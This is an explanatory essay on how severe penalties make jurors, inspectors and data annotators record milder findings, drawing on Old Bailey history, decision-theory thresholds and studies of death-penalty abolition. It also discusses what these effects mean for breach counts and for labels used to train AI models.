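# How severe penalties make human raters, jurors and auditors more lenient

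## How a severe penalty can soften a finding

People sometimes bend a judgement to avoid the punishment that a rule attaches to it. Jurors, supervisors who rate staff, safety inspectors and the annotators who label text for training AI models all look at a case and record whether it breaks a rule, and how seriously. That record is the *finding*, and the *penalty* is the formal consequence that the rules attach to it, whoever imposes it. *Softening* is a shift towards milder findings on the same evidence because the penalty is severe. English lawyers had a name for one form of it in the eighteenth century, when many thefts carried a death sentence.

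### Thirty-nine shillings

Around 1809, a jury at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, tried Bridget Macallister for stealing a ten-pound Bank of England note in a dwelling house. The prosecution clearly proved the theft, but the jury convicted her of stealing property worth thirty-nine shillings, although the note was worth two hundred. According to the history website Brewminate, anyone who stole goods worth more than forty shillings from a dwelling house faced an automatic death sentence, which explains the jury's figure. The law reformer Sir Samuel Romilly told the story to the House of Commons in May 1810 while arguing for a bill against that penalty, so he had every reason to pick a striking case.

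The practice was fairly common. William Blackstone called it "pious perjury", and Nott repeated the phrase in *State v. Bennet*, an 1815 South Carolina decision. He granted that it looked absurd for jurors to value goods under twelve pence when every witness swore to more, but added that courts had indulged the habit until it became law. In an essay in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity*, the legal historian John Langbein counted 31 guilty verdicts at the Old Bailey session of October 1754. In 14 of them, juries either lowered the value of the goods or convicted of a lesser offence.

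Figures for the whole century show the same pattern. According to London Lives' *The Criminal Trial*, Old Bailey juries between 1690 and 1800 acquitted 38% of defendants and convicted another 20% on a reduced charge. In the nineteenth century, they acquitted 23% and convicted 4.5% on a reduced charge. London Lives attributes the earlier figures partly to jurors' reluctance to send any but the worst offenders to their deaths. That is plausible, but the courts changed in other ways too. For instance, magistrates and police came to drop weak cases before trial, which would lower acquittals whatever the penalty. Researchers have since used abrupt changes in Old Bailey punishments to isolate the effect of the penalty.

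Jurors could say what they believed had happened and leave the penalty to someone else by convicting a defendant and recommending mercy. In January 1807 William Marsden, aged 19, and James Butler, aged 15, were tried for stealing three one-pound notes and some silver from a shop till in a dwelling house. The transcript in the National Archives' *Proceedings of the Old Bailey, 14 January 1807, page 93 (Second session)* records that both were convicted in full and sentenced to death, and that the jury recommended mercy because of their youth. The recommendation had some prospect of success, as Digital Panopticon's *The Old Bailey Criminal Trial* estimates that about 60% of people sentenced to death in the eighteenth century received pardons.

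Judges sometimes had to insist that jurors keep compassion out of their verdicts. Thomas Rolf, who was out of work and had a third child on the way, robbed a woman on the highway and apologised to her as he did it. He was tried in October 1754, in the same session in which juries returned those 14 reduced verdicts. The judge, Sir Dudley Ryder, told the jurors that "compassion could not justify finding contrary to truth". They convicted Rolf but asked Ryder to intercede for him, and Rolf got a free pardon.

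### Severe and disproportionate

Severity is how much a penalty hurts the person who receives it, while disproportion is the gap between the penalty and what the rater thinks the breach merits. A severe penalty can therefore still seem deserved. Langbein's essay in the Ames Foundation volume draws on 177 cases from four Old Bailey sessions between 1754 and 1756. When juries convicted someone of highway robbery or stealing livestock, they always returned a capital verdict. They leaned strongly against one for theft from shops and houses, unless the crime was especially audacious or seemed to be the work of a gang. The defendants faced death in all of these cases, so severity alone cannot explain the difference.

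The sample is small (four highway robberies and six livestock thefts came to trial), and disproportion is only one possible explanation. A juror could spare a shoplifter the death penalty by valuing the stolen goods a few shillings lower, but stealing a sheep was a capital crime whatever the sheep was worth. Jurors may have been more lenient where the law gave them an easy way to convict on a lesser charge.

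A penalty can also become more disproportionate without becoming more severe. Under the old common law, theft of anything worth more than twelve pence carried death, and by Blackstone's day that limit was some eight hundred years old. Prices had risen many times over, so the same penalty now applied to trifling thefts. Sir Henry Spelman, an earlier lawyer whom Blackstone cites, had complained that everything had become dearer except human life. A scheme today has the same problem if it attaches a fixed sanction to a category whose contents change over time, because the raters' sense of fairness changes while the rulebook stays the same.

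### Four places where softening enters

A severe penalty can affect the record of an event by changing how a rater perceives the evidence, how sure the rater needs to be, which category the rater writes down, and whether anyone reports the case at all.

**Perception.** A rater who dreads the outcome may see the evidence as weaker than it is, judging a witness less certain or the damage smaller. This is hard to detect afterwards because the rater sincerely believes the finding. Eighteenth-century infanticide trials show the difficulty. London Lives describes surgeons and midwives who helped accused women by declining to confirm that the baby had been born alive, and pleas of temporary insanity that usually succeeded later in the century. No Old Bailey jury convicted anyone of infanticide after 1775. Jurors may have honestly doubted the evidence or welcomed a reason to acquit, and the verdicts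 would look the same either way.

The **threshold** is how sure a rater must be of a breach before recording one. A juror who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty may still acquit because that is not sure enough to hang someone. Langbein found that virtually every case resting on a single accusing witness ended in acquittal. He reads this as the ordinary standard of proof of the time. A court that hanged thieves may well have had a stricter standard than one that fined them, but his sample cannot settle whether it did.

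**Downgrading.** Here the rater has no doubt about the breach but records it in a milder category that carries a smaller penalty. The Macallister verdict is a clear example because the face value of a banknote is beyond dispute. That value serves as a *reference judgement*, a judgement of the same matter that the penalty cannot influence. Langbein calls these reduced verdicts sentencing decisions, and the procedure of the time supports him. Judges could not directly choose between death and transportation (shipping the convict to a colony), so the jury made that choice through its valuation. A value under one shilling reduced the sentence further, from transportation to whipping. Raters will be most tempted to decide the penalty through the finding when the rules let nobody else adjust it.

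A severe penalty can keep victims from reporting a crime at all. Romilly spoke of employers who would rather lose their property than live with the memory of having sent a servant they knew to the gallows. Langbein agrees that many victims stayed silent, but he cites the magistrate Henry Fielding, who in 1751 blamed the cost and trouble of a prosecution as well as forgiveness. A study that looks only at verdicts misses these unreported cases.

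Once people learn to expect a softened finding, they can also soften the accusation itself. The woman whom Rolf robbed thought she had lost more than eight shillings, but she charged him with taking five because the magistrate John Fielding had advised her to value the money "rather under than over". Langbein suspects that magistrates and clerks regularly gave such advice, guided by the verdicts juries usually returned. People can also switch from one way of softening to another. If a scheme abolishes its milder categories, some raters who used to downgrade a breach will record nothing rather than record the full breach.

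### Other reasons for a mild finding

Many mild findings come from *general leniency*, a rater's tendency to judge mildly whatever the penalty is. In principle, changing the penalty while holding the evidence fixed distinguishes this from softening, because only softening changes with the penalty. In practice, the two are hard to separate. The historian Bernard Capp argues that early Old Bailey juries used age and gender to justify pious perjury. A jury that spared a boy may have been lenient towards boys in general, or may have been horrified at hanging one, and only a comparison with boys who faced lesser punishments could show which.

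Bribery and dependence on the party being judged are also different from leniency caused by a severe penalty. An auditor who fears losing a client has a reason to soften the report even when the penalty for the client is trivial. Such incentives can also lead to harsher findings. The Crown paid forty pounds for the conviction of a highway robber, and professional thief-takers brought false charges to collect such rewards.

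A tired inspector may miss one breach and imagine another, so random errors partly cancel over many cases. The errors from softened findings don't cancel, because they are all in the lenient direction. Averaging more raters per case therefore reduces random error but doesn't remove the softening if all the raters work under the same penalty.

### The threshold rule

The threshold is the only one of the four routes with a clean mathematical treatment. It starts from the two mistakes a rater can make. A *false positive* is a recorded breach that never happened, and a *false negative* is a real breach that the rater missed or excused. Teitcher (2017), in *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions*, credits John Kaplan, a law professor at Stanford, with first applying decision theory to jurors in the late 1960s. Kaplan assumed that correct convictions and correct acquittals are equally desirable,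 so only the mistakes matter.

Let p be the probability, in the rater's own estimation, that a breach occurred. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the rater records a breach, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, since the finding is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the rater records none, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Recording is the better choice when

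(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and solving for p gives the threshold rule:

**record a breach only if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).**

If a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal are equally bad, the threshold for conviction is 0.5. Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. But Teitcher cites surveys in which students and people eligible for jury service weighed the two errors about equally.

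A harsher penalty raises C_FP, because someone wrongly punished suffers more. If C_FN stays the same, the threshold rises. But C_FN may increase too. If the two costs go from 10 and 1 to 100 and 10, their ratio is unchanged and the threshold remains 0.91. This can easily happen when the penalty is harsher because the offence is worse. Both a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal are graver mistakes in a manslaughter case than in a theft case. An experiment that compares a grave charge with a light one may therefore find no change in the threshold, even if jurors follow the rule exactly. Under the rule, the threshold shifts only when the *ratio* of the two costs changes, as it plausibly does when the penalty becomes harsher for the same offence.

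Kaplan's simplification hides something that matters for the Macallister jury. Those jurors had clear proof, so p was close to 1, and no threshold of 0.91 could have held them back. To cover such cases, add a third cost, C_TP, for what the rater dislikes about penalising someone who really did it. The threshold becomes

C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP).

If C_TP is zero, this is the old rule. As C_TP rises towards C_FN, the threshold rises towards 1. Once the rater thinks the penalty for a real breach is worse than letting the breach pass, no amount of evidence will produce a finding. A disproportionate penalty raises the threshold through C_TP, and it needs a different remedy because better evidence helps a rater who is afraid of convicting the innocent but not one who thinks the guilty do not deserve the punishment.

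The rule describes how a consistent rater would decide, given how bad each kind of error would be. Experiments are needed to find out whether real jurors decide this way, and whether they should is a separate question.

### A worked example

Calculating how much a raised threshold changes the record also requires a model of the evidence. A simple one comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adopted. In this model, a rater reduces each case to a single number, the strength of the evidence for a breach. Innocent cases vary in score because some look suspicious by chance. Their scores form a bell curve with an average of 0, and the scores of real breaches form another with a higher average. In the equal-variance version of the model, both curves have the same spread, which is used as the unit of measurement. The distance between the two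 averages, in those units, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It measures *discrimination*, how well the rater tells breaches from non-breaches regardless of where the threshold lies.

Take d′ = 2. The curves overlap, so mistakes are unavoidable: a cut-off halfway between the averages would misjudge about 16% of each group. Suppose also that 20% of cases are real breaches, which makes the odds 1 to 4 before the rater sees any evidence. At a score of x, the curve for breaches is e^(2x − 2) times as high as the curve for non-breaches. Multiplying by the starting odds gives the odds of a breach once the rater has seen the evidence: e^(2x − 2) / 4. The threshold rule tells the rater to record a breach when these odds exceed the cost ratio R = C_FP / C_FN, which happens when

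x > 1 + ln(4R) / 2.

For R = 1 the cut-off is 1.69, and for R = 10 it is 2.84. The areas of the two bell curves beyond those points give the results for 1,000 cases, of which 200 are breaches:

| Cost ratio | Threshold (probability) | Cut-off score | Breaches caught, of 200 | False positives, of 800 | Total recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.69 | 124 | 36 | 160 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.24 | 81 | 10 | 91 |
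| 10 | 0.91 | 2.84 | 40 | 2 | 42 |

At a cost ratio of 1, the rater catches about 62% of breaches and wrongly flags 4.5% of innocent cases. At a ratio of 10, those figures drop to about 20% and 0.2%. There are 200 breaches in every row, but the recorded breach rate falls from 16% to about 4%. A manager who watches only the recorded rate could easily conclude that the new penalty had eliminated three-quarters of the misconduct.

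About 96% of recorded breaches are real at the higher ratio, compared with 77% at the lower. But overall accuracy falls from 888 correct judgements in 1,000 to 838, because the extra misses outnumber the false positives avoided. The increase from 1 to 10 is an illustration, and nobody has measured it in a real scheme. The model also assumes that the rater knows the base rate exactly, which few raters do.

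The size of the effect depends on how clear the evidence is. When raters can tell breaches from innocent cases more easily (d′ = 3), the same change in how errors are weighted lowers the recorded rate from 19% to 12%. When the two look much alike (d′ = 1), it lowers the rate from 6% to fewer than two findings in 10,000 cases. A severe penalty should therefore remove the largest share of findings in categories where raters have to interpret (tone, intent, negligence), and the smallest share where the evidence is close to conclusive.

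The model also shows why changes in perception and threshold are so hard to tell apart. A rater who raised the cut-off from 1.69 to 2.84 would produce exactly the same findings, case by case, as one who kept it at 1.69 but saw every case as 1.15 units weaker than it was. Only their stated confidence would differ. If a case just missed the stricter cut-off, the rater with the raised threshold would say they were about 90% sure of a breach but record nothing, while the rater with the altered perception would put the chance of a breach at just under one half.

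## Deciding whether a softened finding is an error

A rater may be right to want more proof before recording a breach that leads to dismissal, if the finding exists to authorise the dismissal. But when findings are used to count how often people break the rule, the same caution makes the count wrong. Anyone who runs a scheme therefore has to decide what its findings should record. Lawyers have argued about this choice for juries since at least the 1960s.

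### Proof that rises with the penalty

John Kaplan, who first applied the threshold rule to jurors, thought they should take the penalty into account. He claimed that in any rational system the probability needed to convict "will vary with the crime for which the defendant is being tried", and even with the particular defendant (reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on his 1968 article, *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*).

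Louis Kaplow objects in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes can make both errors more harmful, as in the manslaughter example earlier. He adds that a stricter standard of proof can increase the number of false convictions. This could happen if, for instance, weaker deterrence led to more crimes and so to more trials.

Kaplan's reasoning can also imply that the gravest crimes should require less proof. Ross (2023) gives examples in *Criminal Proof*. An acquitted serial attacker may attack again. A mistakenly freed terrorist may do enormous harm, while the law limits how severely a wrongly convicted defendant can be punished. If the harm from wrong verdicts alone set the threshold, a court might convict a suspected terrorist on weaker evidence than it would need for a suspected shoplifter, perhaps even when innocence is more likely than guilt.

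Ross finds this unacceptable. Ross argues that a guilty verdict licenses the community to stop inquiring and blame someone, so the evidence must at least be strong enough for a reasonable observer to believe outright that the person is guilty. Ross would demand more evidence as the punishment gets harsher, because a mistake harms the accused more. For Ross, the danger of freeing a guilty person never lowers the standard. Someone who finds the evidence of a sexual assault too weak to believe, and then remembers how dangerous such offenders are, has a reason to check the evidence again but no new reason to blame the accused.

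Ross also accepts that the same offence may need stronger evidence under a legal code with harsher punishments. By that reasoning, a company that raises the penalty for falsifying a safety log from a warning to dismissal could properly ask for more proof. His argument does not justify recording no breach when a rater has overwhelming proof of one.

### Refusing an unjust penalty

That rater needs a different defence, usually one drawn from *jury nullification*, in which jurors acquit someone they believe is guilty because they reject the law or its punishment. Its defenders argue that legislators cannot foresee every case, that jurors share responsibility for what follows their verdict, and that a punishment no longer deserves obedience if ordinary citizens refuse to impose it. Old Bailey juries saved people from hanging by undervaluing the goods they had stolen, and Parliament later abolished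 the death penalty for most thefts.

It is hard to know how many of those jurors were protesting. Ross mentions protest as another explanation for jurors' leniency under harsh punishments, but points out that the public widely accepted the death penalty in the historical cases he cites. That is weaker evidence against protest than it looks, because someone can accept hanging for highway robbery and reject it for shoplifting. The Old Bailey verdicts of the 1750s fit that attitude well.

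Critics answer that lenient juries also do harm. Koppl's *Comment on Laudan* (2018) opens with the eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville, who thought the "Lenity of Juries" was crueller to a populous state than the rack. Jurors can use their power to refuse unjust punishments to block just ones too, as all-white juries in the American South did when they acquitted white men who had killed black people.

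The case for nullification is weaker still for paid raters. Jurors are citizens whom the state summons to judge one case, and they return their verdict in public. An annotator or auditor has agreed to apply someone else's rule, usually works out of public view, and can often complain to a manager. A rater who finds a penalty intolerable can refuse the case, or can record the breach and object to the penalty, much as the jury did when it convicted Marsden and Butler and recommended mercy. If raters would lose their jobs for objecting, the case for quiet nullification is somewhat stronger.

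### What silent softening costs

The case against softening is that a rater's job is to establish what happened, while a legislature, judge or manager decides the penalty and answers for that decision. Raters who soften a finding are also deciding the penalty, but they aren't accountable for it.

Raters who soften a finding also hide their disagreement with the penalty from the people who could act on it. If forty inspectors write "no breach" when they believe "breach, but dismissal is too harsh", their manager may think the penalty is working instead of seeing a reason to reconsider it.

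Silent softening also makes outcomes depend on who judges the case. Raters differ even before they think about penalties. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite numerous studies in which lay people and lawyers understood "reasonable doubt" in very different ways, so that one defendant may go to prison while another goes free on nearly identical facts. Picinali (2015) reports in *The threshold lies in the method* that American mock jurors given no definition matched the phrase to widely varying probabilities, some unacceptably low. Private opinions about the penalty add to this variation. If two raters in the same office used the thresholds of 0.50 and 0.91 from the worked example, the first would be about three times as likely as the second to record a real breach.

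### One standard or several

American law officially has a single standard for all criminal convictions. In *In re Winship* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The case concerned a boy who faced up to six years' confinement, and the Court thought it preposterous to give him any lesser protection (Buisman, 2024). The severity of the consequence therefore mattered to the judges, but as Teitcher notes, they did not hold that the standard gets stricter with harsher punishment.

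Erik Lillquist argued in *Recasting Reasonable Doubt* (2002) that the reasonable doubt standard should vary from case to case. Courts refuse to define the phrase clearly, and he took this as tacit permission for jurors to adapt it. *Is Reasonable Doubt Reasonable* (2003) quotes his remark that the lack of controversy implies "we are pretty happy with the way the standard operates". The lack of controversy is weak evidence of consent, because jurors deliberate in private and few people know what standard they apply.

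Picinali (2013), in *Two meanings of 'reasonableness'*, argues that reasonable doubt does not fit a sliding scale. He considers a doubt reasonable when there are reasons to support it, and a witness's poor eyesight is the same reason to doubt an identification whether the defendant faces a fine or life in prison. Vorms and Hahn (2019), in *In the Space of Reasonable Doubt*, argue instead that whether a doubt is reasonable always depends on the decision at hand. Much of the dispute is over whether "reasonable" describes the support for a doubt, which the penalty does not affect, or whether the doubt should stop someone from acting, which depends partly on the consequences of acting.

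Even theorists who base the standard of proof on consequences disagree about how high it should be. Laudan and Saunders (2009), in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, look for agreement on the value of all four trial outcomes, including correct convictions and correct acquittals. They reject the common belief that any plausible set of values must produce a very high standard. For example, with C_FP = 10 and C_FN = 1, the extended threshold formula gives 0.91 if a correct conviction has no value. If a correct conviction has a benefit of 9, C_TP is −9 and the threshold falls to 10 / (10 + 1 + 9), or 0.50.

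Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, proposes a lower standard of proof for serial offenders. A reply, *Tradeoffs Between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, calls this unconstitutional under existing precedents and suggests long periods of supervised release for violent felons instead. A court could then try a new offence as a breach of the release conditions, which would achieve much the same result through a separate procedure with its own purpose. American civil courts already vary their standard openly. They normally ask which side is more likely to be right, but they require "clear and convincing" evidence to find fraud or revoke someone's citizenship.

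### Whether to tell raters the penalty

If the threshold should depend on the penalty, jurors seem to need to know what it is, but most American criminal juries are not told. Kaplan called this secrecy "hard to defend", and Teitcher describes the usual argument for ending it, which is that jurors guess the sentence anyway and may guess badly. After a judge gave the Stanford swimmer Brock Turner six months in jail for sexual assault in 2016, one juror wrote to complain that the punishment did not fit the crime. He had evidently expected a harsher sentence when he voted to convict.

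Ross also favours telling jurors the usual range of punishments. Professional judges know the likely sentence because they decide many cases, so keeping it from juries creates an arbitrary difference between jury trials and trials decided by a judge. He is less sure about telling jurors the sentence a particular defendant faces, because a repeat offender's longer sentence could reveal past convictions. Kaplan wanted jurors to hear about mandatory minimum sentences but approved of hiding criminal records from them, although both affect how serious a wrong verdict would be. The MIT notes suggest this is inconsistent.

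The argument for keeping the penalty secret is that it has no bearing on whether the defendant committed the crime, so jurors who only have to find the facts don't need to know it. Labelling and auditing schemes can also set a numerical threshold centrally and give it to raters, which courts avoid doing. Raters can then apply the right amount of caution without knowing the penalty, though many will know or guess it.

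### One finding, several uses

Most of these arguments concern verdicts used mainly to decide whether to punish someone. In a company or content-moderation team, a finding may also go into a yearly count of breaches and a training set for an AI model. If reviewers set a higher threshold for finding a breach because the penalty is severe, the count can be too low and some training examples can be mislabeled.

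The first difficulty is that "no breach" is ambiguous. Ross observes that courts have no standard of proof for innocence, so a "not guilty" verdict covers both people who almost certainly did nothing and people who probably did it. In *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent*, Laudan (2015) initially assumes that about half of the people acquitted at trial are guilty, and he suspects that the true share is higher. His estimate is largely a guess, and other scholars have attacked his use of crime statistics, but an acquittal rate still doesn't measure how many defendants are innocent.

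A threshold of 0.91 is too high for counting breaches. In the worked example, it produces only 42 findings, although 200 of the 1,000 cases are real breaches. The total is right at a threshold of about 0.38, where 58 misses and 58 false positives cancel out. That threshold would be far too low for dismissing people, since many of those it caught would probably be innocent. The total would also be wrong if the number of real breaches changed. If it fell to 100 and the raters kept the same cut-off score, they would record about 137. A safer method is to have raters write down the probability of a breach in each case. If their estimates are accurate on average, the sum of those probabilities gives the expected number of breaches without any threshold.

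At a threshold of 0.91, the raters label 958 cases "no breach", but 160 of them are real breaches. If these labels were used to train a model, about one in six of the "no breach" examples would be wrong. A rater who was merely cautious would miss the breaches with the weakest evidence. But if raters soften some categories more than others, the model also learns that conduct with a harsh penalty is more acceptable than similar conduct with a mild one.

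A manager may want to re-inspect a machine as a precaution because there is a 30% chance that someone skipped a safety check. Ross calls this "hedging", and it doesn't require believing that anyone is guilty. If raters report only suspicions strong enough to justify discipline, the manager won't learn that the machine needs another look.

### Open thresholds and false records

Suppose a company tells its inspectors to record falsification only when they are at least 90% sure, because the penalty is dismissal. An inspector who is 80% sure and writes "no breach" has followed the rule, and the finding is mild but accurate if all its readers know about the threshold. If an inspector privately adopts the same threshold, the record is misleading because readers cannot tell what "no breach" means. An inspector who is certain of the falsification and still writes "no breach" has made a false statement,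 as the Macallister jury did about the value of the banknote.

A useful test is whether the rater could put the real reason for softening the finding in the file. "About 80% sure, below the required 90%" is acceptable. "He did it, but I don't want him dismissed" is an objection to the penalty, and it belongs in a separate field from the finding.

Employers have good reason to put thresholds in writing, despite a respectable case against it. Hiding the error rate leaves employees and auditors unable to judge the scheme, and the errors happen anyway. The case against comes from Tribe, who argued in *Trial by Mathematics* in 1971 that a precise standard openly concedes that courts will convict some innocent people. He thought saying so would do too much harm. Courts do depend on public trust, and *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* recalls the Supreme Court's view that the high standard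 is "indispensable to command the respect and confidence of the community".

Written guidance can also be more concrete outside a courtroom. Picinali explains that judges give jurors little help if they define reasonable doubt in the abstract, but interfere with the jurors' job if they say which facts should create doubt. The manager of a labelling scheme isn't restricted in this way and can provide worked examples near the threshold.

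A scheme can settle the matter in three steps before anyone starts rating:

1. **Name the uses.** List every decision, statistic and training set that will draw on the finding, including those that other departments plan.
2. **Say which error each use tolerates.** Dismissal can tolerate missed breaches better than false accusations. A count needs the two kinds of error to balance, or needs estimates that allow a correction. Training data needs labels that mean the same thing whatever the penalty.
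3. **State the threshold in writing.** Give one threshold for each use, apply it to everyone, and keep the rater's own estimate. For the safety logs, the instruction could read: "Enter how likely you think it is that the employee knowingly made a false entry. Disciplinary action requires at least 90%. Record lower estimates too."

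## What trials and mock juries show

Written thresholds are useful only if penalties change what people record. Most of the direct evidence that they do comes from juries. In the nineteenth century, Old Bailey juries convicted more readily after Parliament removed the death penalty for an offence. Experiments with mock jurors, who read or watch a simulated case and give a verdict, have produced weaker and more mixed results.

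It is hard to tell from real trials whether harsh penalties make jurors more lenient, because serious crimes usually carry harsher penalties. If juries acquit accused murderers more often than accused shoplifters, the penalty may be the reason, or murder may be harder to prove. To separate these explanations, researchers need cases where the penalty changes but the offence stays the same.

### The end of the death penalty, one offence at a time

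Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, found two changes in punishment in Old Bailey records from 1772 to 1871. One was the abolition of the death penalty for fraud in 1813, shoplifting in 1820, animal theft and forgery in 1832, housebreaking in 1833, burglary and robbery in 1837, and rape in 1841. Most people who would have faced death for these crimes then faced transportation instead.

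The two economists used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that convictions for sheep-stealing rose from 60% to 75% after 1832, while convictions for offences whose penalty stayed the same rose from 60% to 65%. Whatever raised the second rate, such as a new police force, probably raised the first as well. The economists would therefore subtract those five points and attribute the other ten to the reform. This assumes that without the reform, both rates would have changed by the same amount.

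The analysis covers almost 105,000 verdicts from 1803 to 1871, in 25 categories of offence. The online appendix by Bindler and Hjalmarsson gives these estimates of what abolition did:

| Outcome | Change (percentage points) | p-value, standard test | p-value, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted of any charge | +7.6 | 0.047 | 0.113 |
| Convicted of the original charge | +15.9 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
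| Convicted of a lesser offence, among those convicted | −15.3 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| Recommended for mercy, among those convicted | −6.0 | 0.006 | 0.044 |

A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the penalty made no difference. The stricter test makes more allowance for the small number of offence categories, because 105,000 verdicts in 25 categories provide less evidence about a reform than 105,000 unrelated verdicts would. The rise in convictions for the original charge holds up under both tests, but the rise in overall convictions is less certain.

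Total convictions rose by 7.6 points and full convictions by 15.9, so convictions on a lesser charge must have fallen by 8.3 points. Roughly half of the extra full convictions therefore replaced convictions on a lesser charge, and the rest replaced acquittals.

The effect of abolishing the death penalty depended on the type of crime. Hjalmarsson said in a podcast interview (*Probable Causation*, Episode 31, 2020) that abolition raised the share of property defendants convicted on the original charge by 21%, but the share convicted on any charge by an insignificant 2%. For violent and sexual offences, it raised the share convicted on any charge by 37%. Before abolition, jurors in property cases could undervalue the stolen goods and convict on a lesser charge. Most violent crimes had no lesser charge, so jurors who wanted to avoid a death sentence had to acquit.

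If a scheme has milder categories, raters can soften many findings while the breach count stays almost level, as the total did for property crime, and the change shows up in the severity grades. If the scheme has only "breach" and "no breach", softening lowers the count.

Abolition also raised the chance of conviction for violent crimes more for women (30 percentage points) than for men (18 percentage points). Some of the earlier leniency towards women was therefore a response to the severe penalty rather than general leniency.

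### Twenty-two points or 7.6

The American Economic Association (AEA), which published the study, gives larger numbers in its summary, *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). It reports that abolition raised the chance of conviction on any charge "by 22 percentage points, 37 percent for violent and sex offenses". This presents 22 points as the effect for all crimes, but the appendix and Hjalmarsson both put that effect at 7.6 points, or about 11% of the average conviction rate.

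The 22 points and the 37% are probably the same result in two units. A 22-point rise is a 37% rise if the average conviction rate is about 59%, which is plausible for these offences. The figures for men and women also support this, since a weighted average of 18 and 30 points could be 22 but not 37. The summary seems to apply the words "violent and sex offenses" to only one of the two numbers.

### What else could have raised convictions

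The reforms may have changed which cases reached the court. Victims who had refused to prosecute a servant when the penalty was death could now do so, and some of them would have had excellent evidence. Their cases would raise the conviction rate even if jurors judged exactly as before. Milder penalties could also have drawn in weaker cases that nobody had thought justified a hanging, which would lower the rate.

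Bindler and Hjalmarsson found no consistent jump in the number of prosecutions. Their estimates range from 33 fewer cases a year per offence to 37 more, depending on how they model the long-run trend, and the average offence had only about 68 cases a year. The two estimates that allow for curved trends are close to zero, but one is very imprecise. There is no sign of a large increase in cases, though the estimates can't rule out a moderate change.

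The evidence could have improved even if the number of cases stayed steady. The economists therefore searched the trial transcripts for words such as "evidence", "police" and "witness", and found no increase around the reforms. If anything, the words became rarer. In a sample of 301 passages containing the word "evidence", it was used to affirm that there was some in about 80% and to deny it in 15%. Word counts are a crude measure of proof, since a trial with a single witness who saw everything may have a very short transcript.

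Guilty pleas could also distort the result. If milder penalties persuaded the most obviously guilty defendants to plead guilty, juries would have seen weaker cases on average and convicted less often, which would hide some of the effect of severe penalties on jurors' leniency. Few defendants pleaded guilty early in the period, so the distortion was probably small.

The comparison may also be distorted because the same jury tried many cases in a row over one to three weeks. In later work that Hjalmarsson described to Probable Causation, she and Bindler found that a guilty verdict raised the chance of another in the next case by 7% to 14%. Jurors who became more willing to convict sheep-stealers could therefore have become more willing to convict defendants whose penalty had not changed. The comparison would then understate the reform's effect.

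A more serious rival explanation is the Prisoners' Counsel Act of 1836, which gave people accused of felonies the full right to a defence lawyer. In *The Right to Counsel*, McCannon and Porreca (2022) compared felonies with misdemeanours, whose defendants had long been able to use lawyers. They found that the felony conviction rate rose after the Act, and by a similar amount for defendants who hired no lawyer. They suggest that juries had been reluctant to convict in one-sided trials, just as they had been reluctant to hang thieves.

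Part of the 37% rise for violent crime may be a response to fairer trials. Three of the four violent and sexual offences that lost the death penalty did so soon after the Act, robbery and wounding in 1837 and rape in 1841. Some of the comparison offences were misdemeanours, which the Act did not affect. This is less of a problem for the property reforms because most came before 1836, but their later years also include trials under the new rules.

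### Uncertain reform dates

Dating the reforms is harder than looking up the statutes. Bindler and Hjalmarsson treated an offence as reformed from the first year in which the court passed no death sentences for it. If a new law took effect mid-year, some trials under the milder penalty ended up in the "before" group. In *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation*, Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu (2025) use this coding as an example of misdating a reform and show that such errors bias the standard estimates.

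The errors usually make an effect look smaller, because the "before" period already includes some of that effect. *Misclassification in Difference-in-Differences Models* (Denteh and Kédagni, 2022) shows that such errors can also reverse the effect's sign if they are related to the outcome in certain ways. In a version dated May 2026, the two economists re-analyse five offences that all lost the death penalty in 1832: animal theft, coining, forgery, sodomy and theft from a place. Using a single reform year also avoids the problem that arises when offences reformed early serve as a comparison for those reformed later.

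Convictions on the original charge rose by 16.6 points in this narrower sample, close to the 15.9 in the original study. If the dating errors are unrelated to the verdicts, the true rise could be as high as 18.9. Convictions on any charge rose by 6.6 points, but the standard error was 6.7, so the data are compatible with no change. Most of these offences were non-violent, and the original study also found little change in overall convictions for such crimes.

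People may also react to a reform before it takes effect. Jurors who expected Parliament to abolish hanging for forgery could have started convicting forgers early, or refused to convict until the law changed. Hjalmarsson said forgery was the only offence for which she had seen signs that people knew abolition was coming. The results stay much the same when the economists leave out any single offence, including forgery, and conviction rates did not change significantly in the years just before the reforms.

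The downgrading result still holds under a stricter statistical test, in a narrower sample and after correcting for misdated reforms. The evidence that juries also acquitted more often is strongest for violent crime, but that is where the effect of the penalty is hardest to separate from the effect of the lawyers' reform.

### The halt of transportation

The other change in penalties came from outside the courts, when the American Revolution closed the colonies to British convicts in 1776. Before the war, about three-quarters of sentences were to transportation, usually for seven years. After 1776, the courts sent convicts to prison or to hard labour on hulks moored in the Thames. Ships began taking convicts to Australia in 1787.

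The end of transportation clearly reduced the severity of punishment for crimes that did not carry the death penalty. According to the AEA, this raised the conviction rate by about 5 percentage points. Hjalmarsson reports that juries were 8% less likely to convict while transportation was available, which is consistent with the AEA's figure if the average conviction rate was a little over 60%. The same juries showed no change for capital crimes. Courts replaced transportation with prison in some of those cases and with death in others, so the expected penalty could have risen or fallen.

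That contrast supports softening, but the evidence is weaker than for the death penalty. Almost every offence could lead to transportation, so the study had no adequate comparison group and only compares the years before and after. The war could also have affected convictions by changing who was in London or what they stole. When transportation resumed, convictions fell, as softening predicts, but the fall was not statistically significant.

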